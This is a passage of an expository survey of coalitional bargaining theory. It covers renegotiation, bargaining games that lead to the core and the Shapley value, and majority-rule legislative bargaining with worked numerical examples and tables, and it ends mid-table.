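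Bloch shows that when shares are fixed and players disagree about whom to join, a game may have no stationary equilibrium in which players don't randomise. Suppose Ann most wants to pair with Bob, Bob with Carol and Carol with Ann. Bob will accept Ann's offer only if Carol would refuse him. Carol will refuse him only if Ann would accept her, but Ann won't accept Carol if she can have Bob. Bloch notes that the problem would disappear if the players could bargain over shares, because one of them could then offer better terms to a reluctant partner.

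Okada's *The Nash Bargaining Solution in General n-Person Cooperative Games* gives a related test for games with externalities in which a lottery picks each proposer. The test uses the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement, with each gain weighted by that player's chance of proposing. All the remaining players cooperate at every stage of the talks only if no coalition can gain by leaving when the players left behind respond with their own Nash bargaining solution. Equal shares in the public-goods example fail this test because a player who leaves can expect the other two to keep cooperating, which gives her 16 instead of 12.

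### Calling the missing player back

In the models so far, a coalition that has signed an agreement leaves the talks for good. But in the pair game with a = 0.9, the two partners and the third player could all gain from a new agreement that brings him in. Seidmann and Winter (1998), in *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation*, compare games where players must leave once they carry out an agreement to games where they can keep bargaining. If they can keep bargaining, they always end up in the grand coalition, but they can't reach it in one step when the core is empty.

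Okada adds renegotiation to the random-proposer game. Each new agreement must include everyone in the current one, and the current payoffs remain in force if the new talks fail. The players reach an efficient agreement after at most n − 1 rounds.

Consider the pair game with very patient players and equal chances to propose. The first proposer forms a pair, keeping 2a/3 and giving a/3 to the partner. In the next round, all three players negotiate over the remaining 1 − a, and each expects a third of it. The final payoffs are

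(1 + a)/3 for the first proposer, 1/3 for the partner and (1 − a)/3 for the third player.

With a = 0.9, these are 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033. Without renegotiation, the third player would refuse such a small share. With renegotiation, he accepts it because the other two already have a binding agreement and he can no longer replace either of them.

This protection also gives the first proposer a reason to start with a pair when it isn't necessary. If a = 0.5 and renegotiation isn't possible, patient players all sign at once for about 1/3 each. With renegotiation, the first proposer ends up with 0.5 and the third player with 0.167. Forming the pair first lets the proposer offer the partner only 0.167, which she accepts because she expects another 0.167 later. Renegotiation therefore removes the waste when a is high but makes the division less equal, even in games that were efficient without it.

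The detour has a cost if players receive payments in every round, because the pair earns less than all three would. With a = 0.9 and δ = 0.9, they lose 0.01 of the total, compared with 0.1 if the pair were final. All three are certain to sign at once only if

δ ≤ 3(1 − a)/(3 − 2a),

which is 0.25 when a = 0.9 and 0.75 when a = 0.5. More patient players are readier to spend a round in a smaller coalition to improve their position.

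Okada (2018), in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, applies the idea to talks that players may choose not to attend. If someone stays away, the players renegotiate in the next round, starting from the existing contract. When the talks are unlikely to break off, there is an efficient equilibrium in which everyone attends in the first round and agrees on the Nash bargaining solution.

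These results require players to ignore past play, apart from the agreement already in force. Without that restriction, negotiations can stall. Ray and Vohra describe four players who earn 3 together. Players 1 and 2 earn 1 as a pair, and so do players 3 and 4. The two pairs may form and never merge, because anyone who receives an offer refuses it and demands the whole extra 1 from merging.

Kyle Hyndman and Debraj Ray (2007) rule out such outcomes by assuming that a player prefers others to gain when he loses nothing by it. Someone in an inefficient agreement can then propose a better one without risk, since his current payoff is secure. He gains if the others accept, and they would refuse only if they expected something even better, which he would also be content with. Ray and Vohra report that under this assumption, in games without externalities and with finitely many possible states,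 every equilibrium in which players don't randomise eventually reaches an efficient agreement, even if strategies depend on the past.

### Renegotiable and temporary agreements

A renegotiable agreement stays in force until the signatories a change would affect consent to that change. A temporary agreement expires, after which any member can leave.

Suppose player 1 has left, so the payoffs are 16, 7 and 7. If agreements are renegotiable, players 2 and 3 can dissolve their pair, which lowers all three players' payoffs to 6 for one round. All three then sign an agreement for 12 each, which player 1 can't leave without the others' consent. Dissolving the pair is worthwhile for players 2 and 3 if δ is above 1/6. If they are less patient than that, they can instead pay player 1 to return. Full cooperation adds 6 to the total, and sharing this equally would give the players 18, 9 and 9. Both routes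 lead to full cooperation, but paying player 1 to return rewards her for having left, since she gets 18 instead of 12.

Now suppose that agreements last only one round, and that all three can act together first whenever everyone is separate. A player who leaves full cooperation gets 16, then 6 when the others dissolve their pair, then 12 again. Staying is better if

12 + 12δ > 16 + 6δ,

which means δ > 2/3. Patient players therefore keep cooperating.

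If the outsider gets 19 instead of 16, a player gains by leaving at any discount factor below 1, because 19 + 6δ is more than 12 + 12δ. The players then cycle from full cooperation to a pair and an outsider, to complete separation, and back to full cooperation. Each averages about 9.67 per round over the cycle, compared with 12 under permanent cooperation.

### Failed partnerships and ransoms

With externalities, renegotiable agreements don't guarantee efficiency either. In Ray and Vohra's "failed partnership" example, a three-way partnership earns nothing, and the other payoffs are as follows.

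| Partners | Payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 6, 6, 6 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 0, 10, 10 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 5, 0, 5 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 5, 5, 0 |

Suppose players 1 and 2 are already partners. All three players would get more if the partnership ended, but player 1 won't agree to end it because players 2 and 3 would then form their own partnership and leave him with 0. If player 1 is patient, he keeps his 5, and the inefficient partnership lasts in every equilibrium.

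Players 2 and 3 could solve the problem by promising never to become partners, but a court might not enforce that promise once player 1 had given up his own contract. They can also solve it if they are able to pay player 1 enough up front, the equivalent of more than 5 per round, to release player 2. They can afford this because each of them will then get 10.

Upfront payments can also create waste. In one game of the kind Armando Gomes and Philippe Jehiel (2005) studied, three players get 6 each while they are separate. If any two become partners, they get 4 each and the outsider gets 0. Nobody has a reason to form a partnership without upfront payments, but with them, two players can accept a temporary loss and wait for the outsider to pay them to separate. Any two players can then do the same again. When a lottery picks each proposer, no stationary equilibrium stays at the efficient outcome.

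Gomes and Jehiel find that upfront payments lead to efficiency in the long run if there is an efficient outcome that no group can leave without the consent of everyone hurt by its leaving. Hyndman and Ray obtain long-run efficiency without upfront payments if the grand coalition can always give every player at least as much as any other coalition structure would. Both results assume stationary strategies and finitely many states. For coalitions that can grow but not shrink, Gomes (2005) proves a related result without limiting the number of states.

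Hyndman and Ray's condition is weaker than it may seem, because a grand coalition need not act as one unit. A company can set up competing research teams, and partners can agree by contract to work separately and not form new partnerships. In the failed partnership, such a contract would restore efficiency if it could last forever. Where the condition fails, efficiency may depend on the starting point. Under mild assumptions, every three-player game has some starting point from which patient players can reach an efficient outcome, but Hyndman and Ray give a four-player game in which every stationary equilibrium is inefficient from every starting point.

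## Bargaining games that lead to the core

In the seller game, patient players settle on a price of about ½ under the first-rejector rule and nearly 1 under the random-proposer rule. Theorists have also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a solution such as the core and looking for a bargaining game that leads to it.

### What counts as support

A bargaining game fully supports the core if every equilibrium gives a core division and every core division is the outcome of some equilibrium. Some theorists accept a weaker result, in which the outcomes of a family of games, such as one game for each list of recognition probabilities, together make up the core.

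Designing a game that leads to the core is too easy if there are no limits on the rules. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) describes a "trivial mechanism" in which the players receive a division from the chosen solution if they all agree on it, and a bad outcome otherwise. The same rules support any solution, so we learn nothing about the core from them. A game is more informative if its rules describe steps that bargainers might really take and don't mention the solution.

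### Rules that produce the core

In the seller game, the core gives the seller the entire value of 1, so a bargaining game that supports this outcome must rule out a sale at a lower price, such as 0.6.

Motty Perry and Philip Reny (1994) do this by letting any player speak at any moment. As Platt describes their game, time is continuous, only one proposal is active at once, and any player can replace it with another. A proposal becomes binding when every member of the proposed coalition has agreed to it. If the seller and buyer 2 are about to agree on 0.6, buyer 3 can interrupt by proposing 0.7, which the first-rejector rule doesn't allow.

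The freedom to interrupt could also protect a division outside the core, as in Platt's example of a player who lures away a member of a proposed pair. Perry and Reny prevent this by requiring stationary strategies. If players would accept the outsider's offer after hearing the coalition's proposal, they would also accept it before. The player it tempts would therefore have proposed it already, so the outsider can't hold it back until the coalition makes its proposal. Roger Lagunoff (1994) used similar reasoning for the game in Platt's example, but the reasoning fails there because players can respond to earlier proposals.

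Roberto Serrano and Rajiv Vohra (1997) instead let only the members of a proposed coalition respond to the proposal. All players first name a default division and an order of play. If they disagree, each has to act alone. If they agree, the first player in the order can propose a coalition and a division of its worth, and the default applies if any member refuses. Suppose the default is (0.6, 0.4, 0). If the seller or buyer 3 moves first, the two can agree on 0.8 for the seller and 0.2 for buyer 3, and buyer 2 cannot intervene. No coalition can improve on a default of (1, 0, 0).

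In a game by Evans (1997), players bid in each round for the right to propose, and even the losers pay their bids. At a price of 0.6, buyer 3 would bid, because he could offer the seller 0.7 and keep 0.3. At a price of 1, nobody can gain by proposing, so nobody bids.

David Pérez-Castrillo (1994) introduces outside employers, who announce a wage for each player, hire a coalition and keep whatever it earns above the wages. At wages of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, an employer could make a profit of nearly 0.4 by offering the seller and buyer 3 slightly more than other employers do. Competition removes all such profits, and in superadditive games the wages that remain are exactly the core divisions.

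Benny Moldovanu and Eyal Winter (1995) restrict the equilibria rather than the rules. In their game, as in Selten's, a player who refuses an offer makes the next one, and delay does not reduce payoffs. Selten's conditions allow the seller to demand 0.6 and each buyer 0.4, a total of 1.4. A buyer then gets 0.4 if he moves first but may get nothing if someone else does. Moldovanu and Winter consider only order-independent equilibria, meaning strategies that remain in equilibrium and give the same payoffs whoever moves first.

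Each player must then get his full demand every time, so the demands can't add up to more than v(N). They also satisfy Selten's other condition, q(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, so they are in the core. In the seller game, the only such demands are 1, 0 and 0. Conversely, if the game and every smaller game among some of its players have nonempty cores, each core division is the outcome of an order-independent equilibrium.

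### Choosing one core division

When the core contains many divisions, the recognition probabilities (each player's chance of being chosen to propose) can determine which one the players reach. Yan (2002), in *Noncooperative selection of the core*, matches each core division with its own random-proposer game. For the players to reach a core division x, each player's recognition probability must equal his share of the total, xᵢ/v(N).

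If every proposer includes everyone, player i expects xᵢ and accepts δxᵢ. A proposer who included only the members of S would save at most v(N) − x(S) in payments to the others but lose the v(N) − v(S) that they add. Since x(S) ≥ v(S) in the core, the saving never exceeds the loss. In the pair game with a = 0.6, for example, recognition probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 lead to expected payoffs of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Yan proves that these are the only stationary expected payoffs, and that the actual shares approach them as δ approaches 1.

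One can read the probabilities as bargaining power, but then the theory needs an explanation of where that power comes from.

Okada (2011), in *Coalitional bargaining games with random proposers*, lets players differ in patience. An efficient equilibrium gives the generalised Nash bargaining solution, whose weights depend on both patience and the chance of proposing. This solution must be in the core.

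With equal chances and equal patience, that solution is an equal split, which may lie outside the core. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, study this case using a game in which a lottery picks each proposer and only one coalition can form. They define the coalitional Nash solution as the core division with the largest product of payoffs. If the game has a stationary equilibrium that becomes efficient as players become patient, its payoffs approach this division.

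Suppose all three players in the seller game together earn 1.2 instead of 1. An equal split of 0.4 each has the largest product, but it gives the seller and one buyer only 0.8 in total, and they could earn 1 without the other buyer. In the core, neither buyer can get more than 0.2. If a buyer has less than that, moving a little money to him from the seller, who has much more, raises the product. The coalitional Nash solution is therefore (0.8, 0.2, 0.2).

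### Efficient now or only in the limit

The same game shows that efficiency at a given δ differs from efficiency as δ approaches 1. Suppose each player is equally likely to propose. If all three always signed, each would expect 0.4 and accept any offer of at least 0.4δ. A second buyer adds 0.2, so proposers always include him if δ is at most 0.5. If δ is higher, proposers leave out one buyer just often enough to keep the buyers' acceptance thresholds at 0.2.

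| Discount factor | Chance that a buyer misses out | Seller expects | Each buyer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.500 | 0.286 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.784 | 0.202 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

At δ = 0.5 the agreement is efficient, but the expected payoffs are outside the core. For δ between 0.5 and 1, some value is lost, and the payoffs become both efficient and in the core only in the limit as δ approaches 1. Kawamori therefore gives separate conditions for efficiency at each δ and for efficiency in the limit. The employer with two workers followed the same pattern. However, in the 2007 working-paper version of his 2011 article, Okada proves that if the players are interchangeable and the core is nonempty, the grand coalition forms at every discount factor in the only equilibrium that treats all players alike.

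Compte and Jehiel show that a nonempty core doesn't guarantee efficiency, even in the limit. For example, suppose that four players have equal chances to propose. All four together earn 1.6, any smaller coalition with at least two of players 1, 2 and 3 earns 1, and no other coalition earns anything. The coalitional Nash solution is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1).

To hold player 4's payoff down to 0.1, proposers would have to leave her out often. But a pair that leaves her out also leaves out one of the other three players, which lowers the expected payoffs of those three too. When the players are very patient, a pair still forms one time in six. Players 1, 2 and 3 expect 0.45 each and player 4 expects 0.15, for a total of 1.5 instead of 1.6. The seller game with a total of 1.2 avoids this loss because every coalition that forms includes the seller, so leaving out a buyer never weakens the seller's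 position.

### Coalition threats as limits

Vohra and Ray's solution also maximises a product of payoffs. In it, a coalition's threat to leave only sets a minimum, while a single player's payoff if talks fail has a different effect.

Suppose three players share 1.2 and player 1 could earn 0.7 with either of the others. An equal split already gives each pair 0.8, so the threat to form a pair has no effect. Suppose instead that player 1 would get 0.3 if the talks failed. The solution sets aside her 0.3 and then divides the remaining 0.9 equally, which gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.3). She gains from this fallback even though an equal split would have given her 0.4.

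Four of Vohra and Ray's axioms adapt familiar requirements:

- Changing the scale on which we measure a player's payoffs doesn't change the solution.
- Removing options that the solution didn't select doesn't change it either.
- The solution doesn't jump when the game changes slightly.
- Given only two options, the solution doesn't select one if the other is better for someone and worse for nobody.

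Only the expansion axiom is new. Suppose the solution selects x, perhaps in a tie, when the only options are x and y and no coalition blocks either. The axiom requires that we can multiply each player's payoffs by some factor above 1, leave the threats unchanged, and have the solution still select x.

Scaling up the payoffs is equivalent to scaling down the threats. By repeating this step, Vohra and Ray reduce the threats to zero while x remains a solution. The choice between two unblocked divisions must therefore be the same as in a game without coalition threats, where the other axioms lead to Nash's product.

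The result depends heavily on the expansion axiom, which Vohra and Ray call natural and weak. In their example, a rule that subtracts part of what each player could get in smaller coalitions satisfies every axiom except this one. Someone who thinks a coalition's opportunities should count even when they aren't binding has a good reason to reject the axiom.

So far the threats have been given in advance. Under Vohra and Ray's rule, a coalition can threaten only with the division it would itself choose. If the players have equal weights, we therefore need to check only equal splits. In the seller game with a total of 1.2, the seller and a buyer can then threaten only with 0.5 each, so giving the seller 0.5 is enough to stop both pairs from leaving. The solution becomes (0.5, 0.35, 0.35) instead of (0.8, 0.2, 0.2). This solution depends on a strong norm, because without it a seller with 0.5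 could offer buyer 2 a payoff of 0.4 and keep 0.6.

Under this norm, an efficient solution exists even when the core is empty, provided the grand coalition is worth at least as much as any two separate coalitions combined. To show this, Vohra and Ray find the coalition with the highest average worth and assign each member that average, then repeat the step with the remaining players until everyone has a payoff. The grand coalition's worth is enough to cover these payoffs. No coalition that splits its worth equally can give all its members more, because its average would have to exceed that of the earliest group to include one of its members, and that group had the highest average then available.

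Externalities can still prevent efficiency. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, three firms have unit costs of 1, 3 and 5, and the price is 23 minus total output. A cartel of all three earns 121. If one firm leaves, the other two do better by staying together, so the firm that leaves earns 64, 36 or 21.78, depending on whether its cost is 1, 3 or 5. These payoffs sum to 121.78, so the cartel cannot pay every firm enough to stay. The cartel of three identical firms survived because, if one had left, the other two would have split up.

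### Games that lead to the Shapley value

Other bargaining games lead to the Shapley value, which need not be in the core. Player i's Shapley value is the average, over all orders of arrival, of what he adds to the worth of those already present:

Σ [(s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum covers every coalition S that contains i, and s is the number of its members. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with four properties. It divides exactly v(N), treats identical players alike, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and gives each player in the sum of two games the sum of what he gets in each.

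In the seller game, the seller adds 1 unless she arrives first, so her value is 2/3. A buyer adds 1 only if he arrives second, after the seller, so each buyer's value is 1/6. The seller and one buyer get 5/6 between them but could earn 1, so this division is outside the core.

In *Bargaining and Value*, Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) analyze a bargaining game with randomly chosen proposers. Each proposal must include every player still active. If anyone refuses, they all try again with probability ρ; otherwise the proposer drops out with only what she can earn alone. The stationary expected payoffs are the Shapley values for any ρ below 1, as long as adding players never lowers a coalition's worth.

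The calculation is simplest when ρ = 0. If only the seller and one buyer remain, whoever proposes takes everything, so each expects ½. With all three present, there are two cases:

- If the seller proposes, a refusal would leave the buyers with nothing, so she keeps 1.
- If buyer 2 proposes, a refusal would leave the seller and buyer 3 with ½ each. He has to offer them that much and keeps nothing. The same applies to buyer 3.

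The seller therefore expects ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½ = 2/3.

Under Okada's random-proposer rule, the seller can sign with one buyer and leave out the other, which raises the price to nearly 1. In Hart and Mas-Colell's game, a pair can't sign on its own while a third player is active, so the amount a pair could earn matters only because the third player might drop out.

Faruk Gul (1989) reaches the same values with a game in which players meet in pairs, and one buys the other's resources and continues bargaining with both sets. If the two buyers meet first, one buys out the other and then bargains with the seller alone, a position worth ½ to him. If the seller meets a buyer first, the two together hold everything of value. When players are patient and always agree at once, their expected payoffs are again close to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Here the chance that the buyers will combine keeps the seller from getting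 the whole 1.

### Do theorists build in the answer?

The table shows how much the rules matter to patient players in the original seller game.

| Rule | Seller's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| A player who refuses proposes next | About ½ |
| All must agree, and a proposer may drop out after a refusal | 2/3 |
| Players meet in pairs and buy each other out | About 2/3 |
| A lottery picks each proposer, who can name any coalition | Nearly 1 |
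| Anyone can interrupt at any time | 1 |

Critics can reasonably say that a theorist who knows which answer he wants can find rules that produce it. Serrano himself is reluctant to call such games "foundations", because a small change in the rules may change the result. For instance, *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (Serrano, 2020) lists a variant of Hart and Mas-Colell's game that leads to an equal split. Serrano also reports Vicente Salas-Fumás's complaint that this research pays too little attention to the costs of carrying out the procedures.

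Some procedures reach the core without strategic behaviour. *String-averaging bargaining in solidarity cooperative games* (Censor and Dey, 2026) extends a scheme that corrects payoffs step by step. If a coalition's members together have less than its worth, each gets an equal share of the shortfall. If the total is too high, everyone takes an equal cut. In the pair game with a = 0.6, starting from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), players 2 and 3 first gain 0.2 each, and then all three lose 0.133. Repeating these steps leads to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The scheme is useful for computing a core division, but it gives no reason for self-interested players to accept the corrections.

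The criticism is weaker when one set of rules gives sensible answers to several problems. Hart and Mas-Colell's game also leads to the Nash bargaining solution when only the grand coalition can earn anything. In games without transferable utility, the same rules lead to a solution that Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen had proposed independently. Hart and Mas-Colell also show that, within a certain class, every variation of the game that gives the Shapley value with transferable utility also gives Maschler and Owen's solution without it.

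In *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, Maskin makes the broader objection that cooperative solutions usually assume efficiency. He argues that in most economic applications externalities matter, the outcome is inefficient and the grand coalition doesn't form. If he is right, a game that leads to the core explains a result that economists seldom observe.

These bargaining games are most useful for judging where the core is a plausible prediction. Perry and Reny's rules describe an open market where rivals can interrupt a sale reasonably well, and a price near 1 is believable there. Platt doubts that the usual restrictions suit legislatures, where members can make counter-proposals at any time and remember earlier ones. A policy may survive in a legislature because someone keeps luring members away from each coalition that would replace it, so its survival isn't evidence that it is in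 the core.

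## Majority voting and the proposer's share

When a legislature divides a fixed budget by majority vote and no member has a veto, the core is empty. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) shows that procedural rules can still lead to a definite prediction. Its model is a random-proposer game in which a proposal passes if a majority votes for it, so a single refusal does not block it.

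### The closed rule

An odd number n of members divide a prize of 1. Each member is equally likely to be chosen to propose a division. Under a closed rule, the members vote on each proposal immediately and can't amend it.

In the stationary equilibrium, the first proposal passes. All members have the same prospects before the lottery, so each expects 1/n and votes for any proposal that gives her at least δ/n. The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides his own. He pays δ/n for each, gives the other members nothing and keeps

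1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

He and the members he pays form a minimal winning coalition, which would lose its majority if anyone left.

| Number of members | Patient proposer keeps | Each partner gets | Members who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 2 |
| 51 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 25 |

If everyone had to agree, a patient proposer would get only 1/n of the total. Under majority rule he always keeps more than half, because a member who votes no may be left out of the next proposal. In a larger legislature the proposer keeps a little less, but his share is a larger multiple of each coalition partner's. With 51 members, he gets 26 times as much as a partner.

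The result doesn't require unlimited rounds. If there are only two rounds, the last proposer can keep everything, so each member expects 1/n from the second round and accepts δ/n in the first.

The result for the proposer's share depends on stationary strategies. Baron and Ferejohn prove that with five or more members, any division is an equilibrium outcome if the discount factor δ is above (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is 0.875 for five members. A majority votes down any other proposal, and the next proposer gives nothing to the member who made it. These punishments resemble those in Shaked's construction for unanimous agreements. They are hard to sustain if δ represents the chance of re-election, since new members may not know whom to punish.

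The prediction also changes if members know something about who will propose next. In *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019) prove that the first proposer takes the whole prize if members can rule out enough of the possible proposers one round ahead.

When three members always know who will propose next, for example because the order is announced in advance, the first proposer keeps everything. Let c be the largest share that any proposer has to give for a vote. At least one of the current proposer's two possible partners won't propose next. If that member votes no, he can get at most c in the next round, so he accepts δc today. No proposer therefore gives more than δc, and since δ is less than 1, c must be 0. More generally, *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) finds that in three-party games with a limited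 number of rounds, the proposer always gets at least half and at least one other party gets nothing.

### The open rule

Under an open rule, a second member, drawn at random from the others, responds to the proposal. She can endorse it, which sends it to a final vote, or offer an amendment. In Baron and Ferejohn's version, the members choose between the proposal and the amendment, and the winner goes forward to the next round. In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach (2026) first study a simpler game in which an amendment replaces the proposal immediately.

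Three patient members are enough to show why this weakens the proposer. Let V be what a member expects once her own proposal is on the floor. A member who is asked to respond can get V by amending, so she endorses only if the proposal gives her at least V. Suppose the proposer offers V to one partner and keeps 1 − V. There is an even chance that the partner responds and endorses. Otherwise the third member substitutes her own proposal and picks a partner at random, which leaves the first two members with (1 − V)/2 each on average. Therefore

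V = ½(1 − V) + ½ × (1 − V)/2,

which gives V = 3/7. The proposer offers his partner 3/7 and keeps 4/7, compared with 1/3 and 2/3 under the closed rule. He also gets his 4/7 only if the partner is the one who responds, so on average he expects 3/7.

Offering V to more members makes an endorsement more likely but leaves less for the proposer. Baron and Ferejohn concluded that very patient proposers would offer V to a bare majority, so half of all proposals would go straight to a vote.

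Britz and Gersbach argue that this overlooks supporters who would accept a smaller share. A member may want to amend a proposal but still vote for it once someone else has endorsed it, because rejecting it would then mean starting again with a new lottery. At that point, a patient member accepts 1/n, which is less than V. In a large legislature, the proposer therefore gives a few members enough to endorse the proposal and offers only 1/n to each of the others whose votes are needed.

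In a legislature of 51 patient members, the proposer offers 0.054 to each of seven possible endorsers, 0.02 to each of 18 others, and nothing to the remaining 25. Only 14 per cent of proposals go straight to a vote. The table compares the two rules for a legislature of this size.

| Discount factor | Proposer's share, closed rule | Proposer's share, open rule | Members willing to endorse | Average delay, open rule |
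|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 50 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.755 | 0.471 | 10 | 4 rounds |
| Near 1 | 0.510 | 0.269 | 7 | 6.1 rounds |

When members are very impatient, the proposer avoids delay by offering all 50 others enough to endorse the proposal. Very patient members wait longest but lose almost nothing by waiting. The loss from delay is greatest at intermediate levels of patience. At δ = 0.5, the open rule divides the prize more equally than the closed rule, but delay reduces the prize's expected value to a third, so every member expects less. The first proposer expects 0.096 instead of 0.755, and each of the other members expects slightly less, 0.0047 instead of 0.0049.

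For nine or more patient members, the number of endorsers is close to the square root of n, so the average delay grows with the size of the legislature. Britz and Gersbach suggest that a small representative committee work under an open rule and that the full legislature then vote on its decision under a closed rule. They derive their predictions for a particular family of stationary equilibria and don't rule out others.

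### Being chosen and being likely to be chosen

Under the closed rule, a patient proposer in a group of three gets 2/3, while the other two get 1/6 each on average. A high chance of proposing is not necessarily an advantage, because it can also mean that a member must be offered a larger share for their vote, which makes others less likely to choose them as a partner.

Baron and Ferejohn noticed this in the two-round game. Lee's *Recognition probability in legislative bargaining* gives an example with three patient players whose recognition probabilities are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. If the first proposal fails, the second proposer takes everything, so the smallest share each player will accept in the first round equals her recognition probability. Players 1 and 2 therefore choose player 3 as a partner, and player 3 chooses player 2, so nobody chooses player 1.

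| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition probability | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Chance of an invitation | 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Expected payoff | 0.248 | 0.330 | 0.422 |

The player who is most likely to propose expects the least.

This reversal disappears when the number of rounds is unlimited. A player's price then depends on what she expects from the whole game, including invitations. If nobody invited player 1, she would expect less, which would make her vote cheaper until proposers wanted it again. With the same probabilities and patient players, all three expect 1/3. A player who proposes with probability p keeps 2/3 when she does, and receives 1/3 when invited, so her chance of an invitation q must satisfy

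⅔p + ⅓q = ⅓, or q = 1 − 2p.

The invitation goes to player 1 in 28 per cent of cases, to player 2 in 34 per cent and to player 3 in 38 per cent. These differences exactly offset the differences in the players' chances of proposing.

The adjustment reaches its limit at p = ½, where the other players never invite player 1. Any further increase in her chance of proposing therefore raises her payoff. If she proposes 60 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent each, her expected payoff is 0.43.

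Hülya Eraslan's *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model* (2002) proved that stationary payoffs are unique when agreement needs less than unanimity, even if members differ in patience and recognition probability. If members are equally patient, one with a higher recognition probability expects at least as much as one with a lower probability. Eraslan and McLennan's *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in coalitional bargaining* (2010) extended uniqueness to any set of winning coalitions, which may differ between proposers. Eraslan's *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model with risk-averse players* allows for members who dislike risk.

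These results show that the payoffs are unique, but the choice of partners may not be. For example, three identical members have the same expected payoffs whether each chooses a partner at random or always chooses the next member in a fixed circle.

### How far proposal rights can go

Kalandrakis (2004), in *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, proves that every division of the prize is the expected outcome of some stationary equilibrium for some choice of recognition probabilities. This holds for any discount factors and any voting rule under which a winning coalition still wins when it gains members.

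In one of his examples, δ is ½ and a proposal needs the votes of player 4 and at least two of the other three players. Player 4 has a veto, yet all four players expect ¼ if player 4 proposes one time in five and the others propose with suitable probabilities. Another example has three players, one of them a dictator whose vote alone decides the outcome. If he proposes only about 3 per cent of the time, he expects 1/9 of the prize. The other two players make nearly all the offers, and the dictator accepts a small share because he would probably get another small offer if he refused.

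The required probabilities can be extreme. In the seller game, to give the seller 2/3 and each buyer 1/6 at δ = 0.99, the seller must propose less than 4 per cent of the time. As δ approaches 1, this probability falls to zero, because a patient seller with any fixed chance of proposing gets nearly everything. When several players are indispensable, the core allows any division among them, but this protocol can select one. In the model of international agreements in *Links Are Not Enough*, patient indispensable countries split the whole surplus equally.

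Votes still matter in Kalandrakis's account, since changing the voting rule while keeping the recognition probabilities fixed changes payoffs. But changing the voting rule can't produce every division of the prize that changing proposal rights can. With two equally patient players who are equally likely to propose, for instance, no voting rule gives one of them the whole prize. Kalandrakis also points out that constitutions can separate votes from proposal rights, even if large parties in practice have more of both. The European Union did this when large and small countries took equal turns in the presidency of its Council of Ministers but had different numbers of votes.

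### What a block of votes is worth

In *Legislative Bargaining Under Weighted Voting*, Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) keep the chances of proposing equal and let the parties differ in votes. If a party with two votes demands more than two one-vote parties demand together, proposers will include those two parties instead. The large party's expected payoff then falls, and so does the share it will accept, until all parties demand the same amount per vote.

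The parliament with one two-vote party and three one-vote parties, where three votes win, illustrates this. When the parties are patient, the large party expects 2/5 and each small party 1/5. The large party proposes a quarter of the time, buys one vote for 1/5 and keeps 4/5. When a small party proposes, it invites the large party two times in three and pays it 2/5. The large party's expected payoff is therefore

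¼ × 4/5 + ¾ × ⅔ × 2/5 = 2/5.

Montero (2004), in *On the Nucleolus as a Power Index*, shows that the large party expects a 2/5 share whenever its chance of proposing is at most one half. As that chance rises from one quarter to one half, the small parties invite it into their coalitions less often, and at one half they never do.

Payoffs stop being proportional to votes when a party has so few votes that its chance of proposing is worth more than the votes themselves. Snyder and colleagues give the example of the original Council of Ministers of the European Community. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A measure needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Every other country had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg's single vote could never decide the result. The same coalitions win if the weights are 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and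 0 and a measure needs 6.

Let t be the share a proposer must offer for each unit of voting weight. When Luxembourg proposes, it needs all six units from other countries, so it keeps 1 − 6t. It proposes one time in six, so its expected payoff is (1 − 6t)/6. The other countries expect 8t between them. The payoffs add up to 1, so t = 5/42. Each large country then expects 0.238, Belgium and the Netherlands 0.119 each, and Luxembourg 0.048. By contrast, the Banzhaf index, which measures how often a member's vote can change the result, gives Luxembourg zero.

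Luxembourg's share comes entirely from the assumption that it proposes as often as France. If recognition probabilities are instead proportional to votes, Snyder and colleagues find an equilibrium with proportional payoffs. They let a proposer buy the support of part of a bloc, which avoids problems with indivisible parties. Montero (2016), in *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting*, gives an exact condition for proportional payoffs when parties cannot be split. The winning coalitions with the smallest total weight must be varied enough, and every party must belong to at least one of them. She also finds cases where a valuable party asks for little and still isn't invited into a coalition, and others where a coalition larger than necessary forms.

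### The nucleolus as a list of prices

Montero interprets the nucleolus of a voting game as the prices at which parties sell their support, rather than as a standard of fairness. If the recognition probabilities equal the nucleolus, the expected payoffs do too.

When five parties have 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 votes and a coalition needs five votes to win, the nucleolus gives them shares of 3/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 1/9. The smallest total share of any winning coalition is then 5/9. Montero uses balanced weights on the coalitions with this total as the parties' proposal strategies.

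| Coalition | Weight |
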